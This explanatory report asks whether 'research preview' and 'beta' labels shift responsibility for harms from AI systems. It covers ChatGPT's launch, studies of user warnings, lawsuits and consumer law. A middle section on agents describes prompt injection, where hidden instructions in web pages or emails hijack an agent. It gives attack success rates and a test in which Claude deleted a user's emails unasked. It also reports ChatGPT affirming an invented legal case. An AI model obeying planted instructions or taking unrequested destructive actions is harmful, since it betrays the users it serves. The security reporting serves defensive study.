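# Do research-preview labels shift responsibility for harms from deployed AI models?

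## What release labels say and how they could move responsibility

A release label is a word or phrase such as "beta", "experimental", "preview" or "research preview" that a company attaches to a system it has made available. Software companies have long used such labels for versions they regard as unfinished, and AI companies now also use them for systems that anyone with a web browser can open. The best-known case is OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which the company released to the public as a "research preview" on November 30, 2022.

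If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice or accuses a real person of an invented crime, the company can respond that it called the system a preview and told people to expect mistakes. The strength of that defense depends on who was harmed and what they want from the company, such as an admission of fault, money, or a safer system.

### The stages of a software release

The labels "alpha" and "beta" come from IBM, where engineers in the 1950s ran an "A" test before the company announced a product, a "B" test before manufacture and a "C" test before general sale. Today developers usually test an alpha version among themselves, then release a beta version to outsiders, who should expect bugs. At the last stage, general availability, the company calls the product finished and offers it with normal support and terms.

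A beta product can be widely used, and its publisher can charge for it. Google kept the beta label on Gmail until July 2009, after years of wide use. In the early 1980s, a software publisher charged $49.95 for a "pioneer edition" of its word processor, WordVision, which buyers were in effect testing.

Companies define release labels for themselves and change the definitions. Google Cloud (2014), the part of Google that rents computing to businesses, abolished its "preview" phases as confusing and replaced them with alpha and beta. In the blog post *And then there were two* (2020), it reversed course and cut its launch stages to preview and general availability. The post describes a launch stage as a signal about a product's "production-worthiness, supportability, polish, and price", where "production" means live use in a customer's business. The list does not include safety. The labels developed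 as a way to tell customers how far they could build on a piece of software, so a company that uses one to warn that a product may hurt its users is giving the label a new meaning.

Current definitions vary even within one company. The table compares the terms Google uses for Google Cloud, its mapping service and its Gemini AI models, and those in Anthropic's *Features overview*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models.

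| Label | Use in live products | Support and stability |
|---|---|---|
| Preview (Google Cloud) | Test environments only, unless Google states otherwise | No service guarantee or support commitment; lasts about six months on average |
| Experimental (Google Maps Platform) | Generally test environments only | No service guarantee or support obligation; typically lasts up to 12 months |
| Preview (Gemini models) | Allowed | Usually billed; at least two weeks' notice before Google deprecates the model |
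| Experimental (Gemini models) | Typically unsuitable | Unstable; access may change |
| Beta (Claude Platform) | No guarantee for ongoing use | May change significantly or end |
| General availability (Claude Platform) | Recommended | Stable and fully supported |

Google Cloud's "preview" products are for testing unless Google states otherwise, but paying customers may put a "preview" Gemini model straight into their products. This use of the label for Gemini is fairly new. In 2024, Google's *Experimental models* described the experimental models as "available in Preview" and stated that this meant they were not for production use.

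A preview does not reliably lead to a general release. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on November 18, 2025, described it as state of the art, and shut it down on March 9, 2026, in favor of another preview. Google's release log shows no general release of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon went straight to general availability in October 2026. Anthropic tells developers that a feature may enter at any stage and may skip stages.

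A beta label describes the condition of the software, while "research preview" also gives the company's reason for releasing it, which is to learn from how people use the system. OpenAI used the phrase in this sense for its image generator, DALL·E 2, in the spring of 2022. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) describes a small first group of trusted users and a plan to add up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. OpenAI had asked the early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and it counted the images that its systems flagged as possible violations of its rules (under 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly). In July, OpenAI moved DALL·E to beta, inviting a million people and selling extra credits at $15 a bundle (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It removed the waitlist in September, when the service had more than 1.5 million users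 (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022), compared with 200 in the first research preview.

### ChatGPT's launch

Two months later, OpenAI reused the label but dropped the gradual approach. ChatGPT had no waitlist. Rachitsky, who interviewed Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, lists this among the product's "accidental decisions". In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It also said that ChatGPT would be free to use during the research preview.

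New ChatGPT users clicked through three screens, shown in screenshots in *Appendix 2*, a file headed "ChatGPT Disclaimers" that the publisher Springer Nature hosts. On the first, OpenAI called the service "a free research preview" and said its goal was to get outside feedback. It said the system "may occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information", could produce offensive or biased content, and was "not intended to give advice". On the second, OpenAI said its trainers might review conversations and asked users to leave out anything sensitive. On the third, it asked users to rate the answers.

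In the announcement, OpenAI was more open about ChatGPT's faults but also more encouraging about using it. It wrote that ChatGPT sometimes produced plausible but wrong or nonsensical answers and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix, including that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. It also expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material. Yet in the post's first sample conversation, a user asks how to fix a piece of code and ChatGPT proposes a solution, which most people would call advice.

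"Occasionally" may also have understated how often the model made errors. On the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025), research chief Mark Chen recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Ten questions chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, and Chen was speaking from memory more than two years later. Still, his account shows that senior staff had fresh doubts about the model's accuracy at launch.

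On launch day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT was "very much a research release" (thread reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI staff explained the label more fully afterwards. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven reports that Sandhini Agarwal, of OpenAI's policy staff, described the release as a taste of a more polished version of two-year-old technology and an attempt to iron out flaws with the public's help. The researcher Liam Fedus told Heaven that the team had not wanted to "oversell" it. Fedus later gave a blunter reason for modesty in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024): "It couldn't even do arithmetic." Turley said on the OpenAI podcast that the label was partly about outages, and that the message had been "No guarantees. Maybe it goes down."

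OpenAI also seems to have had a commercial motive. According to an article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, the company told staff not to frame the release as a product launch, while Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. A team can want both to learn and to be first, and Turley was glad not to have spent two more weeks on a better model because the feedback was worth more. A wish to limit lawsuits may have played some part, but staff have explained the label in terms of expectations, feedback and uptime.

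OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. A press account that Willison (2023) quotes describes a staff betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported a million within five days. Many employees who had no direct part in the launch, including some in safety roles, had not noticed it. By the first anniversary, Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* reported 100 million active users.

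On February 1, 2023, nine weeks after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) offered faster answers and access at busy times for $20 a month. In an interview that Willison excerpts, Turley said the company badly needed subscriptions because it kept having to take the service down. OpenAI was by now writing about the preview in the past tense, saying in a line quoted by Fast Company that it "allowed us to learn from real-world use". It is less clear when the label disappeared from the free service altogether. The free and paid versions ran on the same family of models, so a subscriber in February was buying better access to much the same system that OpenAI had called a research preview in November.

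Since then, companies have sold products labelled as research previews. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a "research preview" of a programming agent for customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and in May 2026 Anthropic was charging premium prices for a faster mode of its Claude models, also labelled a research preview. The label alone therefore doesn't show how many people have access, whether they pay, or how long the stage will last.

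### Kinds of responsibility, and the people concerned

"Responsibility" covers at least three things that a label might affect differently.

Moral blame depends largely on what someone knew, what they could have done about it, and whether the people exposed to the risk had accepted it. Disclosing faults can reduce a company's blame, but it can also increase it, because a company that describes a danger can't claim it didn't know about it. One party's blame can also increase without reducing another's. A user may be foolish to act on a chatbot's medical advice without checking it, but the company may be just as much at fault as if the user had been careful.

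Legal liability is an enforceable duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty. Shares of responsibility matter here because many courts apply comparative fault, which divides damages among several parties according to their part in the harm. Liability doesn't always follow blame. A careful manufacturer may have to pay for a faulty product, and a reckless company may escape liability because the injured person signed away the claim.

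The practical burden of preventing harm includes testing a model, filtering its output, checking its answers and reporting problems. A label can shift this burden without a court being involved. When OpenAI told people that ChatGPT might be wrong and asked them to report bad answers, it kept the job of fixing the model but left much of the checking to users. Those users may not have been able to check the answers, or may not have known that they were expected to.

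Responsibility for checking and liability for harm can move separately. Users may take on the checking while the developer stays liable for what they miss. A contract may also remove the developer's liability without making anyone else liable, which leaves the loss with the person harmed. The phrase "shifting responsibility" can therefore mislead, because it can suggest that someone else always takes the responsibility on.

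A label's effect on responsibility also depends on who the parties are. The developer chooses the label and knows most about the system. A business customer may build the model into its own service, under its own name, and may or may not pass the label on. It can sometimes negotiate an indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to pay its legal losses. An individual user normally gets the standard terms and a notice on the screen. Outsiders saw no label and agreed to no terms. They include a person a chatbot falsely accuses, a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong summary, and a pedestrian in front of a car running beta software.

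### The basic legal terms

The details differ between countries and between US states, but four ideas recur.

A company is negligent when it fails to take the reasonable care it owes someone and that failure harms them. Whether a company was negligent depends on its conduct, judged by what it knew or should have known and what a sensible company would have done.

Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even without proof that the manufacturer was careless, so courts examine the product rather than the company's conduct. One kind of defect, a design defect, is a danger built into every copy that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Lawyers disagree over whether a chatbot counts as a product.

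A warranty is a promise about the quality of something sold, which the seller may state or the law may imply. Sellers often try to cancel implied warranties with a disclaimer, a statement that denies a promise or limits liability, such as "provided as is". Warranty rules are awkward to apply to a free service, as ChatGPT was in its first weeks, because lawmakers wrote them for sales.

In consumer law, deception is a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It differs from the other three because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a deceptive practice before anyone is injured.

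### How a label could matter

A label could shift responsibility most directly by changing what people expect. Someone who knows that a program is experimental may trust it less, and expectations matter in several parts of the law, including deception and some tests for a defective product. But everything else the company and the product convey also shapes expectations, and can weaken the label's effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a December 2022 tweet quoted by Fast Company that ChatGPT was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness". Users clicked past the notice once, on the first day, but they see a fluent answer every time they ask a question.

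A label might also serve as a warning, meaning a statement of a specific danger and how to avoid it. The text on ChatGPT's first screen only partly fits that definition. "Research preview" names no danger. The sentence about incorrect or misleading information names one, but doesn't say which subjects are riskiest or what to do about them. "Not intended to give advice" is closer to a disclaimer, because it denies a purpose that the product clearly could serve. People who argue that the label warned users usually mean the sentences next to it, and an accuracy warning, not the word "preview", later became important in a defamation suit against OpenAI.

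The label has more definite consequences in a contract. Google's terms put experimental and preview mapping features under a separate heading, "Pre-GA Offerings", so a feature with the label is subject to different terms. Those terms bind only the parties to the contract. Expectations and warnings are similarly limited, because they depend on someone having read the notice. An outsider has neither read the notice nor accepted the terms, so a company that wants to rely on the label against them needs another argument.

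A label can also count against the company that chose it, as evidence of what the company knew. To prove negligence, an injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer that publishes a list of its model's faults supplies part of that proof. In the launch announcement, OpenAI asked in particular for reports of harmful outputs "in real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning ordinary use by ordinary people. A plaintiff could present this as an admission that OpenAI expected such outputs. OpenAI could reply that a careful company looks for faults and discloses them. Both points are fair, but the plaintiff's argument gets stronger over time, because each report makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know. A developer that learns about dangers from a preview also has less excuse for leaving them in place.

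Finally, a label may determine which checks a system goes through before anyone uses it. Some laws treat research and testing more leniently than sale, though ChatGPT's launch may or may not have met the conditions for a regulated experiment. Companies' own safety rules often depend on "deployment", which broadly means making a model available for use. A company that does not count a preview as deployment could release one with fewer tests or without a model card, the document developers publish on a model's abilities, limits and safety results. But DALL·E 2's research preview had tighter controls than the beta that followed, since OpenAI admitted people slowly and restricted what they could share. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a research preview, but opened it to everyone on the first day.

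## What users understand and what previews ask of them

Only experiments can show whether a preview label leads users to expect mistakes and check answers, and no one appears to have run one on the label "research preview". The existing evidence is about similar wording, such as "experimental", "in beta" and "can make mistakes", and most of it comes from short online studies.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compares 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks. It separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. A company that points to its label argues that the user had reason to be skeptical, but the harm came from reliance. Nearly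 all the studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly, so when a warning has no effect, it is often unclear whether people missed it or noticed it and went ahead.

### How people read "beta" and "experimental"

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, came closest to testing a release label. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They showed respondents invented notices and asked them to mark words they liked or found helpful and, separately, words they disliked. One notice described a tool as "experimental and still learning", and that wording got about 2.5 favorable marks for every unfavorable one. The ratio was only 1.3 for the rest of the sentence, about how the tool could be "off the mark", and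 4.0 for "Verify the results" in another notice. A further notice described an app as in beta and advised people to double-check results before sharing them.

These scores measure how much people like the wording of a notice and don't show whether it changes their behavior. An unpopular warning can still work, and Google, which sells AI products, has an interest in notices that don't put customers off. Still, the comments suggest what a bare label leaves out. Some respondents wanted to know how often the AI was wrong and on which subjects, or how to check it. One wrote that having to check results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

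Most people also already knew that AI makes mistakes. In the same survey, 70% said it did so at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never did. So by 2025, most users learned little from a general notice about errors. Such a notice may have been more informative in November 2022, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

People who know that AI makes errors do not reliably check its output. Kelley and colleagues also asked an open-ended question about whether people checked AI output. Of 890 usable replies, 75% described checking at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always", and 24% said rarely or never. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of accuracy indicators for chatbots, 94.7% of respondents said they checked some answers but not all. Only 14 people in a sample of about a thousand said they always checked.

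People may also overstate how careful they are. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a small study of beginners who made charts with ChatGPT, eight participants voiced doubts about its output. One said it could get "pretty big things wrong". Yet participants rarely checked the charts, and ChatGPT did not identify a problem in any of the 42 cases that the researchers judged unusable or less usable.

Whether users check a chatbot's answers seems to depend more on habit than on information. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for facts with a chatbot, found that the best predictor of checking was a person's general tendency to check, whatever the question. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Those who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, though they did better when the chatbot was wrong. Of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question,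 11% said they check only when an answer looks odd. That habit offers little protection against the plausible but wrong answers that OpenAI described when it launched ChatGPT.

### Experiments on warnings

OpenAI later added a short notice to ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak and colleagues tested that wording in a randomized trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, the researchers showed them a reply, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. Some students saw the warning prominently displayed and others did not, but this made no detectable difference to how they took the advice. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the warning helps people catch a clear mistake, but it suggests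 that the notice does little to make even medically trained readers discount a well-argued answer.

A different warning did help in one setting. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to answer difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

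On the logic questions, people without the reminder followed good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the first rate by the second, so 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). It did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean-counting task or accuracy on either task.

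This is the best evidence for the companies' side, because it shows that a fixed, easily added sentence can make people more discerning. But the result was barely statistically significant, in a study that made many comparisons. Participants had also worked out their own answers first, which most chatbot users don't do. Bo and colleagues expect such reminders to become less effective as users get used to them.

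The largest recent experiment tested warning labels on a flattering chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

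The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The stronger ones lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, and made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. None of the banners detectably changed how right people thought they were, or whether they intended to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of an AI system without reducing its influence on them.

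That contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two stronger banners shifted people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations in the hoped-for direction. These estimates were not statistically significant, but they are not much smaller than some of the effects on trust. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.2, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. It is safer to conclude that even an explicit warning that stays on screen the whole time does little.

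A warning might even increase trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. The study is exploratory, with 52 respondents, and its main measure was poor, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold type. The idea is still plausible, and "research preview" seems a good candidate for the same reaction, because the word "research" can suggest expertise as well as uncertainty.

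Specific information about an AI system's weaknesses looks more promising than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors, across three kinds of task, after reading descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence of this kind. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in their review, and a release label is even more general than those warnings.

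### Who gets the blame

Even if warnings do little to prevent harm, they might affect who is blamed for it. Researchers do not seem to have tested this by describing the same AI accident with and without a warning. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) examined whether a label changes how much people blame a car's AI, but the two labels it compared were both positive.

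Other studies show how people divide blame when no warning is mentioned. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked participants about harm from AI systems, including a case in which a patient died. Participants rated the user's duty to prevent harm highest, at an average of 4.93, compared with 4.33 for the developer and 3.27 for the AI. A notice for users to check the output would therefore fit what many people already believe.

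In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants also blamed the human user less when the story included a developer, but their view of the AI was largely unchanged. They judged a developer that had not evaluated its system about the same as one that had evaluated it and ignored the results for profit. This suggests that a company may not escape blame by saying it was still testing.

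The most detailed evidence on how people shift blame comes from an experiment with mock jurors. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. They then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

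In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one of the three moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another divided it among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which reduced the company's share.

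How common this is depends on how the AI's share of the blame should be reassigned. If the company should inherit all of it, then participants shifted some of it elsewhere in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. But a proportional split is also reasonable. By that standard, a substantial minority of those answers (27%) put too little blame on the company and too much on the victim or user.

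Nguyen and colleagues did not vary warnings, but one of their cases included emails that resemble a warning. In that case, an AI system deletes business data, and the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups. One participant cited those emails in assigning the victim half the fault. One answer is weak evidence, but it shows how a company's lawyer might use a notice that the victim ignored.

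Nguyen and colleagues connect their findings to the "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish applies the idea to automated systems, where the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure despite having little control over what the system did. The operator's supposed control protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

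A user who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone when a company gives them the job of supervising a system but not the knowledge, time or means to do it. An instruction to check the output can then put on record that the user was responsible for checks they were never really able to make. The idea doesn't apply to users who could easily have prevented the harm.

### An invented precedent and a false headline

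The best-known case of a professional taking the blame for a chatbot's errors is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A passenger had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz told the court that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm, and a colleague who had signed the brief, and stressed that the lawyers had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them.

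At launch, OpenAI told new users that ChatGPT might produce "incorrect or misleading information". A lawyer could read that as a warning about ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated rule, without imagining that ChatGPT could invent an entire court opinion. Schwartz tried to check, but he relied on ChatGPT, which had produced the error. A warning about invented citations, with an instruction for lawyers to look up each case in a legal database, would have been far more useful.

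Even so, this is a weak example of a moral crumple zone. The lawyers controlled what they filed, had a professional duty to check it, and could have quickly found that the cases were missing from the usual databases. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have since punished lawyers for similar filings, which the courts treated as failures of professional checking. OpenAI was not a party in *Mata*, so the judge did not have to decide whether it had warned people well enough.

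A customer without professional duties may fare better. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal did not expect the customer to check one part of the site against another, and it rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

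The people affected in Apple's dispute with the BBC had even less chance to heed a label. In late 2024, Apple introduced a feature on newer iPhones that used AI to shorten notifications, including news alerts. That December, the feature summarized BBC headlines with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* quotes its statement that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name". Apple declined to comment.

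LBC's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* (2025) reported that Apple promised an update after another inaccurate summary in early January. In its statement, which 9to5Mac printed, Apple began by saying that "Apple Intelligence features are in beta" and that it was improving them with users' feedback. The update would make it clearer when a notification contained an AI summary. Apple also encouraged users to report unexpected summaries.

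The reply did not address the BBC's complaint. Neither the BBC nor Mangione had chosen to test Apple's software. Readers would see the false claim as a BBC headline, and those who had not heard the real news would have no reason to find it unexpected. Apple was in effect asking its customers to catch errors that damaged other people. The software company Basecamp had made a similar objection to public betas years earlier, in *Don't use "beta" as a scapegoat*: "Beta passes the buck to your customers."

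Later in January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news. According to Silicon Republic, Apple planned to bring them back in italics, with a message that the feature was in beta and prone to error, and to let users turn summaries off for particular apps. Those changes would warn readers when they needed it. They would do less to protect the subject of a false headline, who depends on every reader noticing the italics and knowing what they mean. Suspending the feature, which only Apple could do, protected the subjects of headlines as well as readers.

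### Previews that act on a user's computer

A user can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. That safeguard is weaker with an agent, which carries out tasks itself by clicking, typing, or changing files. Anthropic released two agents as research previews: Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in August 2025, and Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, in January 2026.

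Anthropic's main concern about both was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make the agent follow them instead of the user's wishes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had tried 123 attacks in 29 scenarios before releasing the Chrome extension. Nearly a quarter succeeded when the extension had no safeguards and acted without asking for approval. In one test, Claude deleted a user's emails without confirmation. Safeguards cut the success rate to 11.2%.

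The programmer Simon Willison called this "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product could be wise without completely reliable protection. He also noted that Anthropic did not recommend letting the extension work without human approval. The published rate therefore applies to a riskier use than Anthropic advised, but it also shows how much the company relied on the person giving approval.

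Anthropic justified releasing the extension anyway by arguing in its announcement that internal tests can't reproduce everything people ask for or every website they visit, and that attackers keep developing new methods. It therefore began with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan and said it would widen access gradually. This was closer to OpenAI's cautious release of DALL·E 2 than to its launch of ChatGPT. A small trial puts fewer people at risk and can reveal problems that would otherwise appear only after a general release.

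Anthropic's later figures support part of this argument.

| Version | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First Chrome preview, no safeguards | 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | 23.6% |
| First Chrome preview, with safeguards | 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | 11.2% |
| Later version of the Chrome extension | An attacker that adapts and combines known techniques | About 1% |
| Chrome extension with Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal test combining effective known techniques | Under 0.08% |
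| Cowork with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Test first developed for the Chrome pilot | None |

Because the tests differ, the table does not show a single trend, but the improvement is too large to be explained by those differences alone. In a post on its defenses, Anthropic reported significant progress after testing the later extension and the original configuration against the same adaptive attacker. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* still described the 1% rate as a meaningful risk. When Anthropic announced the end of the preview in 2026, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack from the original evaluation worked on the newest models, even without some of the extra safeguards.

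The preview's own contribution is harder to judge. Anthropic had also trained better models, improved its filters and paid experts to look for weaknesses, all of which it could have done without giving customers the product. A perfect score on an old test also doesn't rule out new attacks. Even at a success rate of 0.08%, 800 out of a million attempted attacks would succeed.

The case for a limited trial is weaker for Cowork, because its preview soon stopped being limited. By February 2026, subscribers on every paid plan could use it in the Mac app. In its safety guidance, Anthropic called Cowork "a research preview with unique risks" because it acted on its own and had internet access. It advised users to keep sensitive files, such as financial documents, out of Cowork's reach, to limit its access to websites they trusted, and to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt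 injection".

This warning is much better than "can make mistakes" because it names a danger and some of its advice is easy to follow. A user can decide which folder to share before starting a task. Watching for suspicious actions is much harder, because the user has to know what the agent would normally do, notice a departure from it, and step in before the damage is done. People also use agents so they can do something else while the agent works. Some studies found that people rarely check even a chart in front of them, so there is little reason to expect steady attention to a long series of clicks and file operations.

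When Cowork came out, Willison objected that it was unfair to expect users who aren't programmers to spot signs of prompt injection. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a flaw in Cowork that was already present in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" the flaw. The researchers complained that Anthropic was making users responsible for keeping sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organize their desktops, where many people keep such files.

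Anthropic could answer that it disclosed the risk and that customers chose to use the product. That defense is reasonable against someone who gave Cowork their tax records after reading the advice, but much less convincing against someone who missed a harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones. The second user is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, because they are formally responsible for supervising a system they have little practical ability to control.

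In a later version of the Cowork guidance, Anthropic still instructs users to monitor Claude and adds that they should be especially cautious when Claude operates the computer directly. But Anthropic has also taken over some of the monitoring. Its guidance for the Chrome product describes an automated check that allows actions it assesses as lower-risk and blocks those that look unsafe. The check is part of the default setting in Cowork's browser side panel, so users no longer have to approve every step there. Users still decide which sites and files Claude can access. They can make this choice in advance, and they are better placed to make it than Anthropic.

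## Consumer-protection law: can a beta notice cure a misleading claim?

Anthropic's safety guidance is for people who already have the product. Consumer-protection law also covers what a company tells prospective customers, and a company can break this law without meaning to mislead anyone. A beta notice matters because it is part of what the company told people. If an advertisement made the product look dependable, a court may have to decide whether the notice changed that impression.

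### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out the main US test in a 1983 policy statement. The test starts with the overall impression an advertisement leaves, taking into account its pictures, demonstrations and omissions. A company can therefore mislead people even if every sentence is literally true, and accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline.

The FTC then asks how a reasonable consumer would understand that impression. It ignores far-fetched readings, but if reasonable people could take an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

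Finally, the claim has to matter to people's choices. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about health or safety matter in this way. The test doesn't cover vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable person relies on them.

Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on deceptive practices, so customers who want their money back sue under state law. California courts also ask whether a company was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. Florida's definition of a deceptive act closely follows the FTC's, and Florida courts must give great weight to how the FTC interprets its own rule.

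### When a notice is close and clear enough

In *.com Disclosures* (2013), its guidance on online advertising, the FTC advises companies to put a qualifying notice as close as possible to the claim it qualifies. The notice should be easy to find and understandable without special knowledge. If a format has no room for a necessary notice, the company should not make the claim in that format. The FTC ultimately judges a notice by whether consumers see and understand it, and size and position matter only because they help achieve that.

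A bare "beta" does poorly by that standard, even right next to the claim. A customer can't tell from such a word whether to expect missing features, outages or wrong answers, and Google itself uses "preview" in different ways. "Can make mistakes" is much plainer. Experiments have found that such warnings do little to change behavior, but that doesn't settle the legal question, which is what reasonable people would understand.

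Even a clear notice can only narrow a claim, not cure a false one. If a company advertises an assistant that books restaurant tables and immediately adds that the beta version sometimes gets the date wrong, the two statements are consistent. If it advertised an assistant that never makes mistakes, the same notice would contradict the claim, and the FTC would still regard the advertisement as deceptive. A product's name can be a claim too, which is why California's motor-vehicle regulator objected to Tesla's use of "Autopilot" for a system that drivers had to supervise.

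### The Siri litigation

US courts considered a beta notice on an early AI product long before ChatGPT. Apple introduced its voice assistant, Siri, with the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The phone started at $199, compared with $99 for the older iPhone 4, and seven of Apple's ten commercials for it were about Siri alone.

Four buyers sued on behalf of everyone in the United States who had bought the phone for their own use. They alleged that they had paid extra for an assistant that often failed to understand them. One buyer, imitating a guitarist in a commercial, asked how to play an A chord, and Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" The buyers also cited a Huffington Post blogger who repeated all seven commands from that commercial word for word and found that Siri got two right on the first try.

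Apple had called Siri a beta product in some places and not in others.

| Where | What Apple told people |
|---|---|
| Launch event | The demonstration was "of beta software", and Siri was "not perfect" |
| Press release | Siri would be "available in beta" |
| Website | An orange "beta" label on some pages; often only small print at the bottom; nothing on others |
| Television commercials | Nothing about beta; a closing notice that read "sequences shortened" |

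At the launch, Apple also explained what it meant by "beta", saying "we will add more languages over time and more services over time". Someone who relied on that explanation would have expected the product to gain features later, but would have had no particular reason to expect it to mishear them.

Apple asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Apple argued that the buyers had read its advertising selectively and that the advertising as a whole disclosed Siri's beta status. It relied on *Freeman v. Time* (1995), in which an appeals court rejected a suit over a sweepstakes mailing where the conditions for winning appeared repeatedly and immediately next to the statements they qualified.

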